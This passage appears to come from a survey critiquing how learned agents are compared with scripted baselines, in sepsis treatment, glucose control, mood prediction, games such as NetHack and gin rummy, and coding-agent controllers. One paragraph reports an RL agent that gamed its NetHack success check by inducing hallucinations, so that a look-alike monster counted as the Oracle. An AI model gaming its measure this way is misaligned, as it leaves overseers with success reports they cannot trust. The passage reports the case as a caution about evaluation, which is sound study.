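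In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned the original paper's results, in which a policy of never giving either treatment also beat the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling ignores difficult patients whenever the agent's choices differ from the doctors', so deaths under good care count against the doctors but not against the agent. They also rebuilt the agent and found that it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

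In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug policy scores well because the method evaluates it only on untreated patients, who are the healthiest. They argued that the agent could not have benefited in the same way, because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They also objected that the rebuilt agent used different patients and a different model, and that a single patient is weak evidence. They stressed that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

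They are right about the rebuilt agent, which Jeter and colleagues trained on just 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. But the weakness they use to explain the no-drug result affects every policy, since each is scored on the patients who happened to receive similar treatment. Komorowski and colleagues point out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the agent's action. Even so, few patients would match the agent over a whole stay, which averaged about 14 steps in their development data. Even if clinicians agreed with the agent half the time, only about five of the 79,073 stays would match it throughout.

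### Random doses that beat doctors

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran such sanity checks systematically. Using sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, they compared four RL algorithms with a network that imitates doctors and with five trivial policies. One trivial policy gives no drugs, one gives maximum doses, and one alternates at random between the two. The other two pick from the 25 dose combinations, either with equal probability or at fixed frequencies taken from the training data. Testing all ten policies with nine measures, three rewards, 13 patient groups and five seeds took 17,550 evaluations.

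The table lists the weighted importance sampling estimates for the whole test set, where higher is better. The first reward counts only survival in hospital. The second adds changes in organ failure and blood lactate, and the third uses a hospital early-warning score.

| Policy | Survival | Organ failure | Warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (actual outcomes) | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| No drugs | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
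| Maximum doses | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Random, equal probability | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Random, fixed frequencies | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| Imitation network | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| DQN (RL) | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| CQL (RL) | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |
| IQL (RL) | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| BCQ (RL) | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

Both random policies beat the clinicians with all three rewards, and with the organ-failure reward they also beat every RL agent. Choosing doses at random achieves about 90% of CQL's gain over the clinicians (89.37 against 61.54), so reporting only CQL's and the clinicians' scores would make CQL seem like a major advance.

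This may be because some of these estimates depend on a single patient, or on a few survivors with records of equal length. The repeated 84.29 equals 100 · 0.99¹⁷, the score of a survivor with a full 18-step record, and 86.87 equals 100 · 0.99¹⁴, the score of a survivor with 15 steps. Luo and colleagues trace the problem to treatments to which their model of the doctors assigns very low probabilities. These treatments have the largest weights, and the model is least accurate for them. A standard correction to the model's probabilities made the largest weights even larger.

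The top-ranked policy changes again under other measures. With the warning-score reward, DQN has the best doubly robust estimate, followed by always giving maximum doses. But DQN agrees with doctors less than IQL does, scoring 0.06 against 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the survival reward, the doubly robust estimates for all ten policies lie between −0.95 and −0.35, whereas importance sampling gives most of them 84 to 89.

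RL looked better for some patient groups. Among patients who recovered quickly but whose warning scores fluctuated, CQL scored −1.90, the imitation network −3.01 and the clinicians −3.41. Luo and colleagues consider this evidence of RL's potential, but it is weak because this is one of 12 subgroups and doses chosen uniformly at random also beat the clinicians there, scoring −3.14.

They recommend including trivial policies and an imitation network in every comparison, reporting results by patient group, and trying several evaluation methods and several models of the doctors' behaviour. If a trivial policy beats the clinicians, the estimate is probably wrong. Their study covers one dataset and uses deliberately simple linear models, so more fully developed agents might do better. The fixed frequencies they publish also look wrong, because they put giving no drugs at only 0.14%, while a policy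 of never giving drugs agrees with the doctors far more often.

### Later work on medical records

Some researchers have adopted these checks. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) includes all five trivial policies in a study of mechanical ventilators. But measures still vary between papers. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports agreement with clinicians alongside policy quality and safety, although a policy that copied the doctors exactly would score best on agreement. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) argues that comparing the estimated values of policies trained on different rewards is ill-posed. It instead tests whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to the policy's. This test avoids choosing a reward, but sicker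 patients may also receive more unusual doses, and the study can adjust only for measured differences between patients.

Another approach is to design policies that researchers can evaluate from the records. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds a policy from the treatments that doctors choose most often in each situation. This keeps the effective sample larger, but the paper offers no guarantee that such a policy improves on current practice. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model trained on doctors' decisions proposes doses, and a second model picks among them by predicted long-term value. Estimates are more reliable for policies that stay closer to current practice, but those policies also have less room to improve on it.

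A larger effective sample would not remove bias in the outcome score. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained RL agents on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. The effective sample was only 0.21%, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the long-term score of a fixed policy. The main agent appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). However, disability three months later largely reflects how ill a patient was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from admission data, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

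The subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. Even the original 0.0101 is only about 0.06 points on a seven-level disability scale. Doctors in these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, so there was little to improve. The agent's own value predictions would have been much more misleading, since they gave gains 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

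In a simulator, researchers can estimate a policy's value from recorded data (off-policy evaluation) and then run the policy to check the estimate. *EpiCare*, a benchmark of simulated patients, tests five RL methods and five off-policy evaluation methods, and its reference policies include a standard-of-care rule. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some RL methods consistently beat this rule on EpiCare, but concludes that RL doesn't automatically improve on imitation. Because the diseases are invented, these results show which methods can work, but not which treatment is better.

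### Insulin for simulated patients

The UVA/Padova simulator for type 1 diabetes is more realistic. It models how blood glucose responds to meals and to insulin, the hormone that lowers it, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it for testing. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022), it has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and have to inject it. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages organs over years, while too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

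The standard scripted baseline is the basal-bolus rule, which imitates how people with diabetes dose themselves. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) writes it as

dose = basal rate + carbohydrates/CR + (glucose − target)/CF

The second term applies only at meals, and the third only at meals when glucose is above 150 mg/dL. Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate (CR) and lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL (CF). If a patient eats 60 g of carbohydrate when glucose is 200 mg/dL and the target is 140 mg/dL, the rule adds 6 + 2 = 8 units to the basal rate.

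This rule is already personalised, because the simulator supplies a basal rate, CR and CF for each virtual patient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) describes these values as reasonable, but they may not be optimal. A matched comparison would tune all three for each patient on the agent's objective. The rule also requires the carbohydrate content of each meal as an input. A PID controller normally lacks this information and reacts only once glucose has risen, so the 2020 paper also tests a PID controller that receives meal announcements. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, either an RL agent or a PID controller sets the basal rate, and the same separate rule doses for meals, so neither has an advantage in handling meals.

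The first two rows of the table come from *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose scripted baseline is basal-bolus dosing that suspends insulin when glucose gets low. The other rows come from *Basal-Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes (T1D) Patients Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares glucose control before and after an RL agent adjusts the doses. The last column is calculated by subtracting the time in range and the time above 180 mg/dL from the total.

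| Virtual patients | Time in range: comparison therapy | Time in range: RL agent | Time too low: therapy → agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 77.6% | 80.9% | – |
| Adolescents | 55.5% | 65.9% | – |
| Scenario A | 66.7% | 92.6% | 14.2% → 3.8% |
| Scenario B | 64.1% | 93.9% | 16.6% → 2.2% |
| Scenario C | 58.9% | 78.3% | 0% → 0% |

The agent keeps adults in range about 48 minutes longer per day than the script does, and adolescents two and a half hours longer. When the same study let the agent also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, time in range rose further, to 85.6% for adults and 78.8% for adolescents. In both groups, adding glucagon increased time in range more than replacing the script with the agent had. Comparing the two-hormone agent with the insulin-only script would therefore overstate the benefit of learning, because the difference would include the effect of glucagon.

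The much larger gains in scenarios A and B are probably due to poor dosing in the comparison therapy. Guidelines recommend less than 4% of the time below range, and the comparison therapy far exceeded that. Its time in range also had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in scenario A, so the doses must have been badly wrong for some patients. The agent significantly reduced the average basal dose, which a doctor would also do for a patient with frequent lows. The agent may be good at finding suitable doses, but this comparison can't show whether it is better at this than a doctor or a simple search.

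Safety tests need to count ordinary lows as well as extreme ones. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* reports how often a simulated patient completes a run without glucose falling below 20 or rising above 600 mg/dL. A real patient would need help long before reaching 20. But unlike real patients, the simulated ones never eat something sweet to correct a low, so the simulation may make lows look more dangerous than they are in practice.

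### Predicting that people feel as usual

Personal settings matter just as much when a model predicts a patient's condition as when it treats it. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) used phone location data to predict people's daily stress and happiness, and compared their models with two baselines. The population baseline predicts the same state for everybody, while the personal baseline predicts each person's own usual state every day.

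The models were much better than the population baseline, and a paper could have reported only that comparison. The table compares the personal baseline with models trained separately for each person, on 15 students in one dataset and 31 people in another.

| Yes-or-no prediction | Error: personal baseline | Error: trained model | p-value for an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: stressed? | 29.2% | 29.1% | 0.48 |
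| Second group: happy? | 16.5% | 18.7% | 0.97 |
| Second group: stressed? | 25.2% | 23.4% | 0.24 |

In three further tasks, the models predicted the level of stress or happiness, with errors 2% to 4% higher than the personal baseline's. This gap may exist only because DeMasi and colleagues calculated each person's average from all days, including the day to be predicted, which the models never saw. With 30 days of data, leaving that day out raises the error of a plain average by 3.4%, so the models had apparently learned little more than each person's average.

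For some measures of mood, a person's average explains more than 80% of the variation across a population. A model can therefore look impressive without detecting changes in a patient, as monitoring is meant to do. DeMasi and colleagues found that only about 23% of the papers they reviewed reported a personal baseline. They propose measuring "user lift", the reduction in error compared with each person's own baseline, and testing whether its average is above zero. Their samples were small, so a modest benefit remains possible. The samples also came from the general population, and people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day.

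## Games: hand-written bots and trained agents

Games make it easier to compare scripts with learned agents. The rules of a board game are an exact simulator, the result has no measurement error, and a computer can play thousands of games quickly. Hobbyists have spent decades writing bots, programs that play popular games, so a trained agent often faces a script that the agent's designers did not write.

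### Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2

The best-known results favour learned agents. Until 2015, Go programs played at the level of strong amateurs. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned only by playing against themselves and became stronger than AlphaGo. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players in StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information.

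A weak baseline cannot explain these results, because the agents were measured against professionals who had spent years improving, and no script had come close to professional play in any of these games. But training the agents took enormous amounts of computation, and the Go programs also search through possible moves. OpenAI Five trained for ten months and played a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

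### How AutoAscend plays NetHack

Scripts kept their lead over learned agents in NetHack, a game first released in 1987. The player must explore a randomly generated dungeon of about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and escape. Death ends the game for good. A 2021 competition, run on a research simulator, was open to both scripts and learned agents. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that scripts took the top three places and that no entry came close to winning the game.

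The winner, AutoAscend, has two main parts. One records the state of the game, including the layout of levels the character has left, the monsters in view and the contents of the character's bag. The other chooses among strategies, which are routines for goals such as exploring a level or fighting. A more urgent strategy can interrupt the current one, so fighting replaces exploring when a monster appears, and emergency healing replaces fighting when the character is badly hurt.

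In a fight, a hand-written formula scores 34 possible actions, and the bot takes the best. For hunger, it follows three rules:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat stored food.
3. If the character is fainting, pray, but at most once every 500 turns.

The team found that these rules helped considerably, especially for weak fighters. The character had still fainted from hunger in about a third of the bot's recorded endings.

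AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That entry was a hybrid, with a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for almost everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold gap between scripts and neural agents, presumably because it leaves out the hybrid.

The organisers supplied trained networks as a starting point for the neural track but nothing for the scripts, so teams wrote their bots from scratch, often in many thousands of lines. AutoAscend is a script because people wrote its rules, but it is much more complex than a braking rule with one adjustable number.

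### Imitating the bot

Piterbarg and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to play like AutoAscend. They recorded about 110,000 of the bot's games, totaling more than three billion steps, and noted which strategy chose each action. They then trained networks to copy the bot. Some predicted the strategy before the action, and some also trained with RL. Each network had 48 hours of training on one graphics processor.

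| Controller | Mean score | Median score | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, recurrent network | 658 | 403 | 1.11 |
| Imitation, recurrent network with strategies | 931 | 614 | 1.09 |
| Imitation, recurrent network and transformer | 1,318 | 914 | 1.36 |
| Imitation and RL, recurrent network with strategies | 1,551 | 972 | 1.09 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 | 3.10 |

Strategy labels, a better network and RL all helped, but the best agent still had only about a fifth of the bot's median score. Doubling the size of the transformer network made it perform worse. Adding more recorded games brought smaller and smaller gains, and the mean score levelled off at around 1,000.

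The comparison was not entirely equal. AutoAscend could read the simulator's structured data, while the recordings contain only the text on the screen. The bot also stores its map and inventory explicitly, whereas a network has to learn what to remember. The transformer did much worse without the recurrent part that summarises the game so far, which shows that memory matters. Piterbarg and colleagues wanted lessons that apply beyond NetHack, so they chose not to add knowledge of the game to their networks, which a team seeking only a high score would have done.

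Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) later trained agents for much longer, 30 billion steps, in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*. One part of the network chooses a skill and how long to use it, and the rest learns the skills. These agents did significantly better than ones without separate skills. In most of the experiments, people still had to specify a reward for each skill, so the training relied on some of the same structure that AutoAscend's developers wrote as code.

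### Score and progress in 2026

NetHack's score counts treasure and killed monsters as well as depth, so a character can collect points without getting closer to the amulet. In the 2021 competition, some teams kept weak characters on the first level, where they were safer. The highest-scoring network in the table above had RL added to its training, but it rarely left the first level.

Researchers who test language models therefore often use progression, a measure from the BALROG benchmark. According to Epoch AI, it depends on the highest dungeon level and experience level the agent reaches. A progression of 25% means that about a quarter of human games that got that far ended in a win.

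On this measure, the best published game on the BALROG leaderboard scored 20.6%, played by GPT-6 Astra, according to *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Fox, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 a complete log of its own play, which it could search with code. Its best first attempt reached 25.7%. When it could try the same dungeon five times and keep its log, its best game reached 40.8%.

These results come from the best of many games, so they are a poor guide to a typical one. The best game in each set of five averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, across ten sets. The agent also replays the same dungeon, which gives it an advantage it would not have in a new one.

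Hand-written code helps language models too. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range, to call instead of pressing individual keys. In this hybrid controller, the model chooses the goal and a script carries it out. Average progression rose from 0.7% to 2.0%, and the cost per game fell by 86%. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills and in 3% without them.

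They also trained a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, to use the skills, first by imitation and then with RL. Its mean score was 1,016, and it reached dungeon level 5.9 on average. AutoAscend scored eight times as much but reached only level 3.1 on average. The two tests may have used different starting characters, which strongly affects results in NetHack, but the gap is large enough to show that ranking agents by score and by depth can give opposite orders.

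Language models get their best raw scores when they can improve their own tools. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games, revised their notes and programs, and repeated this 40 times with their weights fixed. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its mean score from about 2,000 to 6,000. Five other models gained little or got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420.

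Language-model agents still appear to trail AutoAscend's mean score of 8,556, although the tests differ in their details. A GPT-5.6 agent set the record for progression in one study, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored only a few hundred points in another. Progression and score are different measures, so these results don't support a single ranking. A direct comparison would run AutoAscend and the language models with the same characters and report both progression and score.

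Even a measure that checks for a specific achievement can mislead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an RL agent that had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the NetHack dungeon. The simulator recorded a success in 40% of games, far more often than for earlier agents. The agent had learned to take a substance that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters, and the simulator counted a nearby monster that looked like the Oracle as the Oracle.

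### A gin rummy expert kept out of training

The NetHack script contains thousands of lines of specialized knowledge, but in gin rummy a few rules are enough to beat small trained agents. Each gin rummy player holds ten cards and tries to arrange them into sets of equal rank or runs in one suit. A player can end the round by knocking when the leftover cards, called deadwood, total at most ten points, or wait for gin, which requires no deadwood and earns a bonus.

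For *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) wrote an expert gin rummy program that calculates the lowest possible deadwood for any hand. It takes the face-up card only if that lowers the deadwood, and discards whichever card leaves the least deadwood. It knocks as soon as it can, unless it already has gin. It ignores what the opponent might hold.

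No agent was trained against this expert, but it was used to grade more than a hundred training runs. It won 70% of games against the earlier champion and 99.5% against random play. The abstract gives its win rate against all trained agents as 70% to 99%, but the best agent won 34.2% of its games against the expert, so the expert can have won at most about 66% of those games.

| Change to the agent | Wins against the expert before | Wins after |
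|---|---|---|
| Smaller, more cautious training updates (TRPO instead of PPO) | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Convolutional network instead of a plain one | 26.7% | 31.1% |
| Compressed description of the cards | about 15% | 6% to 14% |
| Access to the opponent's hand | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| All helpful changes, compared with the earlier champion | about 30% | 34.2% |

The training algorithm made a clear difference, though that comparison used only two seeds, and TRPO needs more computation per step. The network's architecture mattered less, since the intervals for all the designs overlap. The convolutional network took about five times as long to train.

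The choice of opponents mainly affected how stable training was. Training went well when the agent first faced random play, then its own earlier versions, and finally itself. When the agent faced a pool of its earlier versions without this schedule, training broke down after about ten million steps. Choosing opponents that the agent was losing to made no difference.

Rewarding the agent for knocking helped. Making the reward for gin three times the reward for knocking hardly changed its play against the expert, and it still got gin in fewer than 1% of games. This fits the expert's own results, since its win rate against the earlier champion fell from 70% to 15% when Kelidari and colleagues made it wait for gin. If that version had been the baseline, the trained agent would have appeared to win easily.

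The imitation agent, which was trained to copy a language model rather than the expert, reproduced the model's moves almost perfectly on the training examples but won almost no games. It may have relied on irrelevant details that happened to accompany good moves, or its network may have been unable to represent the language model's reasoning. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether a network could learn by copying the expert itself.

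Missing information cannot explain why the agents lost, because the expert uses only part of what the agents see, and showing the agents their opponent's cards did not help. A search program, by contrast, won 85% of games against the expert when it could see the hidden cards and at most 26% when it could not. One remaining difference is that the expert calculates deadwood exactly, while the network has to learn to. Giving the network that number as an input would be an easy way to test whether this difference matters.

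The agents were also small, with about 243,000 parameters, and a ten-million-step run took four hours on ordinary processors. The study is good evidence about which choices help at that scale, but it does not show that the expert would beat an agent with thousands of times more training.

### A heuristic that looks one move ahead

Learning appears to win easily in another study, *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026). The study uses an invented game called FLUX, which starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Players take turns doubling a number or halving it, rounding down, and a number disappears when it reaches zero. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither happens within 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

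Alaswad and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each move in each position. Their scripted baseline looks one move ahead and picks the move with the best hand-written score. The trained agent won all 1,000 games it played as the Amplifier against the script. They consider this consistent with their view that looking one move ahead cannot replace planning.

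But the script also won all 1,000 games when it played the Amplifier against the trained agent. When the trained agent played itself, the Amplifier won every time. Which controller wins therefore depends entirely on which one plays the Amplifier. Repeating the game adds little, because it always starts from the same position. If both controllers always choose the same move in the same position, all 1,000 games are identical.

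Tests against a random opponent are more informative.

| Role, against random play | One-move script | Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinker | 77.6% wins | 89.5% wins |
| Amplifier | 99.5% wins | 98.8% wins |

The agent is clearly better than the script as the Shrinker and about equal to it as the Amplifier. However, the script uses an untuned formula and looks only one move ahead. The agent's tables cover about 3,000 positions for each role, and a program could search a game that small to the end and play it perfectly without any training. The script can therefore represent hasty play, but not the best script that someone could write from the same rules.

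### microRTS: five contests for scripts, then a loss

One approach can also lose its lead when someone puts more work into the other. microRTS is a simple war game for research, in which players gather resources, build bases and train units on a small grid. In its annual contest, which began in 2017, programs have a tenth of a second for each decision. Scripted bots won most of the first five contests, with CoacAI winning in 2020 and Mayari in 2021.

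In 2023, RAISocketAI became the first agent trained with deep RL to win. Its developer, Scott Goodfriend, trained a general agent and then adapted it to particular maps. In tests without the time limit, it regularly beat CoacAI and Mayari.

The scripts' early lead was weak evidence about what a better-trained agent could do, as with the racing agents that Rajabpour and colleagues retrained. The 2023 result also calls for caution, because adapting to known maps was important to the win, and a script's author could tune the script for those maps too.

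### What carries over to safety-critical control

The methods used in games apply to driving and robotics better than the scores do. Researchers can compare many training choices on one scale by testing agents against a fixed opponent that is kept out of training, as in gin rummy. Driving and robotics researchers could use a tuned script in the same way.

A high average means less in safety-critical control than in games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games, an excellent record for a game, but a brake with the same success rate would fail in about one of every 170 emergencies. In NetHack, no outcome is worse than an ordinary early death, while a few very good games can raise the mean score far above the median, as they do for AutoAscend. In safety-critical control, the rare extreme results are mostly bad, so researchers have to report the worst cases separately.

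Agents that keep changing can also get worse. In the study by Singh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go over many rounds of revising its tools, but in the last round it made a mistake in one of them and its results dropped sharply. Such a mistake only loses a few points in a game, but a power-grid controller would need tests before each update and a way to return to the previous version.

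Opponents in games also look for weaknesses. They can easily exploit a fixed rule by trying different responses until one works and then repeating it. The gin rummy expert has never faced an agent trained to beat it, so its win rates do not show how well it would do against one. Learned agents have the same problem if they stop training. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent against a fixed version of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponent played poorly by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into a kind of position that it misjudged. An amateur later learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs.

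How much it matters that a controller can be exploited depends on the task. Ice and wind do not adapt to a controller, so a fixed braking rule can be adequate for them. Other drivers, however, may learn that an automated car always gives way, and an attacker may search for inputs that make it stop. A test with random disturbances would miss both. For such tasks, benchmarks should also test each controller against an opponent trained specifically to exploit it, with the same search budget for attacking the scripted controller and the learned one.

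## Control programs written by AI coding agents

AutoAscend is a strong script, but people had to write its thousands of lines by hand, and few researchers would do that for a baseline. In 2026, much of this work began to take little human effort. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, can write a controller, then repeatedly test it in a simulator, read the logs and revise the code without human help. The language model in FunSearch, the earlier search for bin-packing rules, only proposed short functions, whereas a coding agent also chooses the experiments and investigates why a rule failed.

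Other teams had already used language models to improve small control programs. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Xialiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results comparable to PPO on two standard control tasks. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues) reports Atari scores competitive with deep RL after far fewer game steps.

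### From 387 to 864 points in Breakout

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, wanted cheap test players for a library of game simulators and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write them without neural networks. A plain request for a Breakout strategy produced a mediocre one. Weng then asked for a complete routine, and calls the resulting process heuristic learning:

1. Try the actions and work out what the observations mean.
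2. Write code that reads the state of the game.
3. Write the controller and play full games.
4. Log every score and record videos.
5. Use the logs and videos to find out what went wrong, and edit the code.
6. Remove unnecessary code and check that the score has not dropped.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The first program predicted where the ball would land and scored 99. A later version scored 387, and three more edits raised the score to 864, the maximum.

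| Score | Problem | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 387 → 507 | The ball repeated one path forever without hitting new bricks | After 1,024 steps without a point, shift the paddle's target by up to 12 pixels |
| 507 → 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of such balls |
| 839 → 864 | Late in the game, the shift pulled the paddle away from the ball | Reduce the shift as the ball approaches, and correct for the paddle's delay |

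The program that scored 387 points already returned the ball reliably, so a search that only adjusted its existing numbers might have gone entirely toward improving accuracy. The program needed a new rule, as did the power-grid script until its designers added one that restores the normal layout.

This program reads the ball's position from the game's 128 bytes of memory, while RL agents usually have to learn from the screen image. Codex later replaced the memory reader with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by colour, and this version reached a score of 864 after 14,504 game steps. Weng warns against treating that figure as the number of steps needed to learn Breakout from images, because Codex had already worked out the strategy with the memory version.

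### Planning inside the simulator

For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Codex began with an oscillator, a rhythmic gait similar to the sine waves in the section on robots. It averaged 2,291 points. Steering corrections, retuning and a more complex rhythm raised the average to 3,162.

Codex then added short-horizon planning, a form of model predictive control (MPC) that uses a physics model of the robot to test dozens of small variations on the next few steps of the gait. After more tuning, a single run scored 6,146, and a five-run test averaged 6,006. Weng considers this result typical of deep RL.

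Codex used only 106,300 simulator steps to develop the program, but this figure excludes the steps simulated during planning. One version compares 48 plans of eight steps each, so it simulates 384 steps for every step the robot takes. The planner also has a nearly perfect model of the robot, which a standard RL agent lacks. A fairer comparison would be with an RL agent that can plan with the same model.

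### Uneven results on Atari

Weng also ran the routine on 57 Atari games without human help, running each game three times with images and three times with game memory. The agents were not allowed to read the games' source code. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1.

After about a million game steps, the programs had a median score of 0.32 with images and 0.26 with memory, clearly ahead of PPO. By about ten million steps, two PPO implementations had overtaken them, scoring 0.88 and 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the image programs and 0.59 for the memory programs. Since the programs did better with images, access to memory cannot explain their early lead. Weng also reports a median of 1.18, but this counts only the best of six runs on each game. PPO was much stronger on games such as Atlantis and Road Runner, while the programs did relatively well on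 Tennis and Skiing.

The method showed a limit in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long, precisely timed series of moves before earning any points. One program earned 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 moves without reacting to the screen. Weng presents this as a boundary case rather than a general strategy. The games ran without sticky actions, a common setting that randomly repeats some moves to keep programs from relying on memorised sequences. With that setting on, the sequence would probably fail within seconds.

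### Equal simulation budgets in flow control

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison. Active flow control uses small jets, heaters or moving walls to influence a liquid or gas, for example to reduce drag. On 13 simulated tasks, the paper compares the best script from a coding agent with the best of three RL algorithms. Both methods had the same observations and the same number of simulator steps, and tests that the agent stopped early still counted. The rules banned neural networks, hidden simulator data and copies of the simulator for looking ahead, so a planner like the one for Ant would not have been allowed.

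The script did better on eight tasks, about equally well on two and worse on three. Its clearest win was in a turbulent channel, where it cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for RL. At each point on the wall, the script computes

action = 0.211 · (flow along the wall) − 0.264 · (flow perpendicular to the wall)

using normalised speeds, then smooths the result and limits its size. Without the normalisation, the script loses nearly all its benefit.

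Of the three tasks where RL led, the paper discusses only one in detail and shows RL's lead on the other two only in a summary chart. In the task it discusses, two jets reduce the drag on a cylinder. SAC, the best RL agent, scored 0.0005 and the script −0.1244, though the script still did much better than no control. When the coding agent had data from the whole flow field, its best script scored lower, at −0.3333. When Garnier and colleagues extended the test from 80 steps to 400, PPO became unstable, while SAC and the script remained stable.

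Some of the scripts don't use sensors. The fluid-mixing script, for example, alternates between two wall movements every 42 steps. Like the sine-wave gaits, it gives a minimum score that any agent with sensors should beat. The study compares two automatic searches but includes no script written and tuned by a flow-control specialist, so its results can't show whether either search beats an expert.

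Performance also depended on the language model, with average normalised scores on seven of the tasks ranging from 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.13 for GPT-5.5. The paper's normalisation suggests that 1 stands for the best RL score, in which case only GPT-5.5 beat RL on average.

### Contests against human programmers

AAArena compares coding agents with people. Yang, Liu and colleagues built it for *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top* (2026), using 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that contestants had submitted. A coding agent reads the rules, writes a program and improves it using up to 128 matches against opponents it chooses and 16 evaluations against all the opponents.

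The best of seven configurations, Claude Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code, took first place in six games. No configuration came first in the other six, where the best ranks were between 2 and 15. Tripling one model's budget on four difficult games improved its best program in two of them but did not bring it to first place in any.

Yang and colleagues link the weaker results to complex rules. At least one agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest rule descriptions, but in only one of the six with the longest. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The games with longer rules also have more human programs on average (222 against 98), which makes first place harder to reach regardless of the rules' complexity.

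The winning edits often corrected a misunderstanding of the game. In Dorado, where heroes mine gold and attack the enemy base, sending several heroes to one mine does not increase its yield. A program written by the model GLM-5.3 rose to 14th place after it spread out its miners and tracked when the mines open, and to third after it concentrated upgrades on two heroes.

The ranking favours the agents because each one keeps its best result from evaluations against the opponents it studied, and those opponents never change. A new contest against programmers who could respond would be harder for the agents.

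### Exams on unseen games

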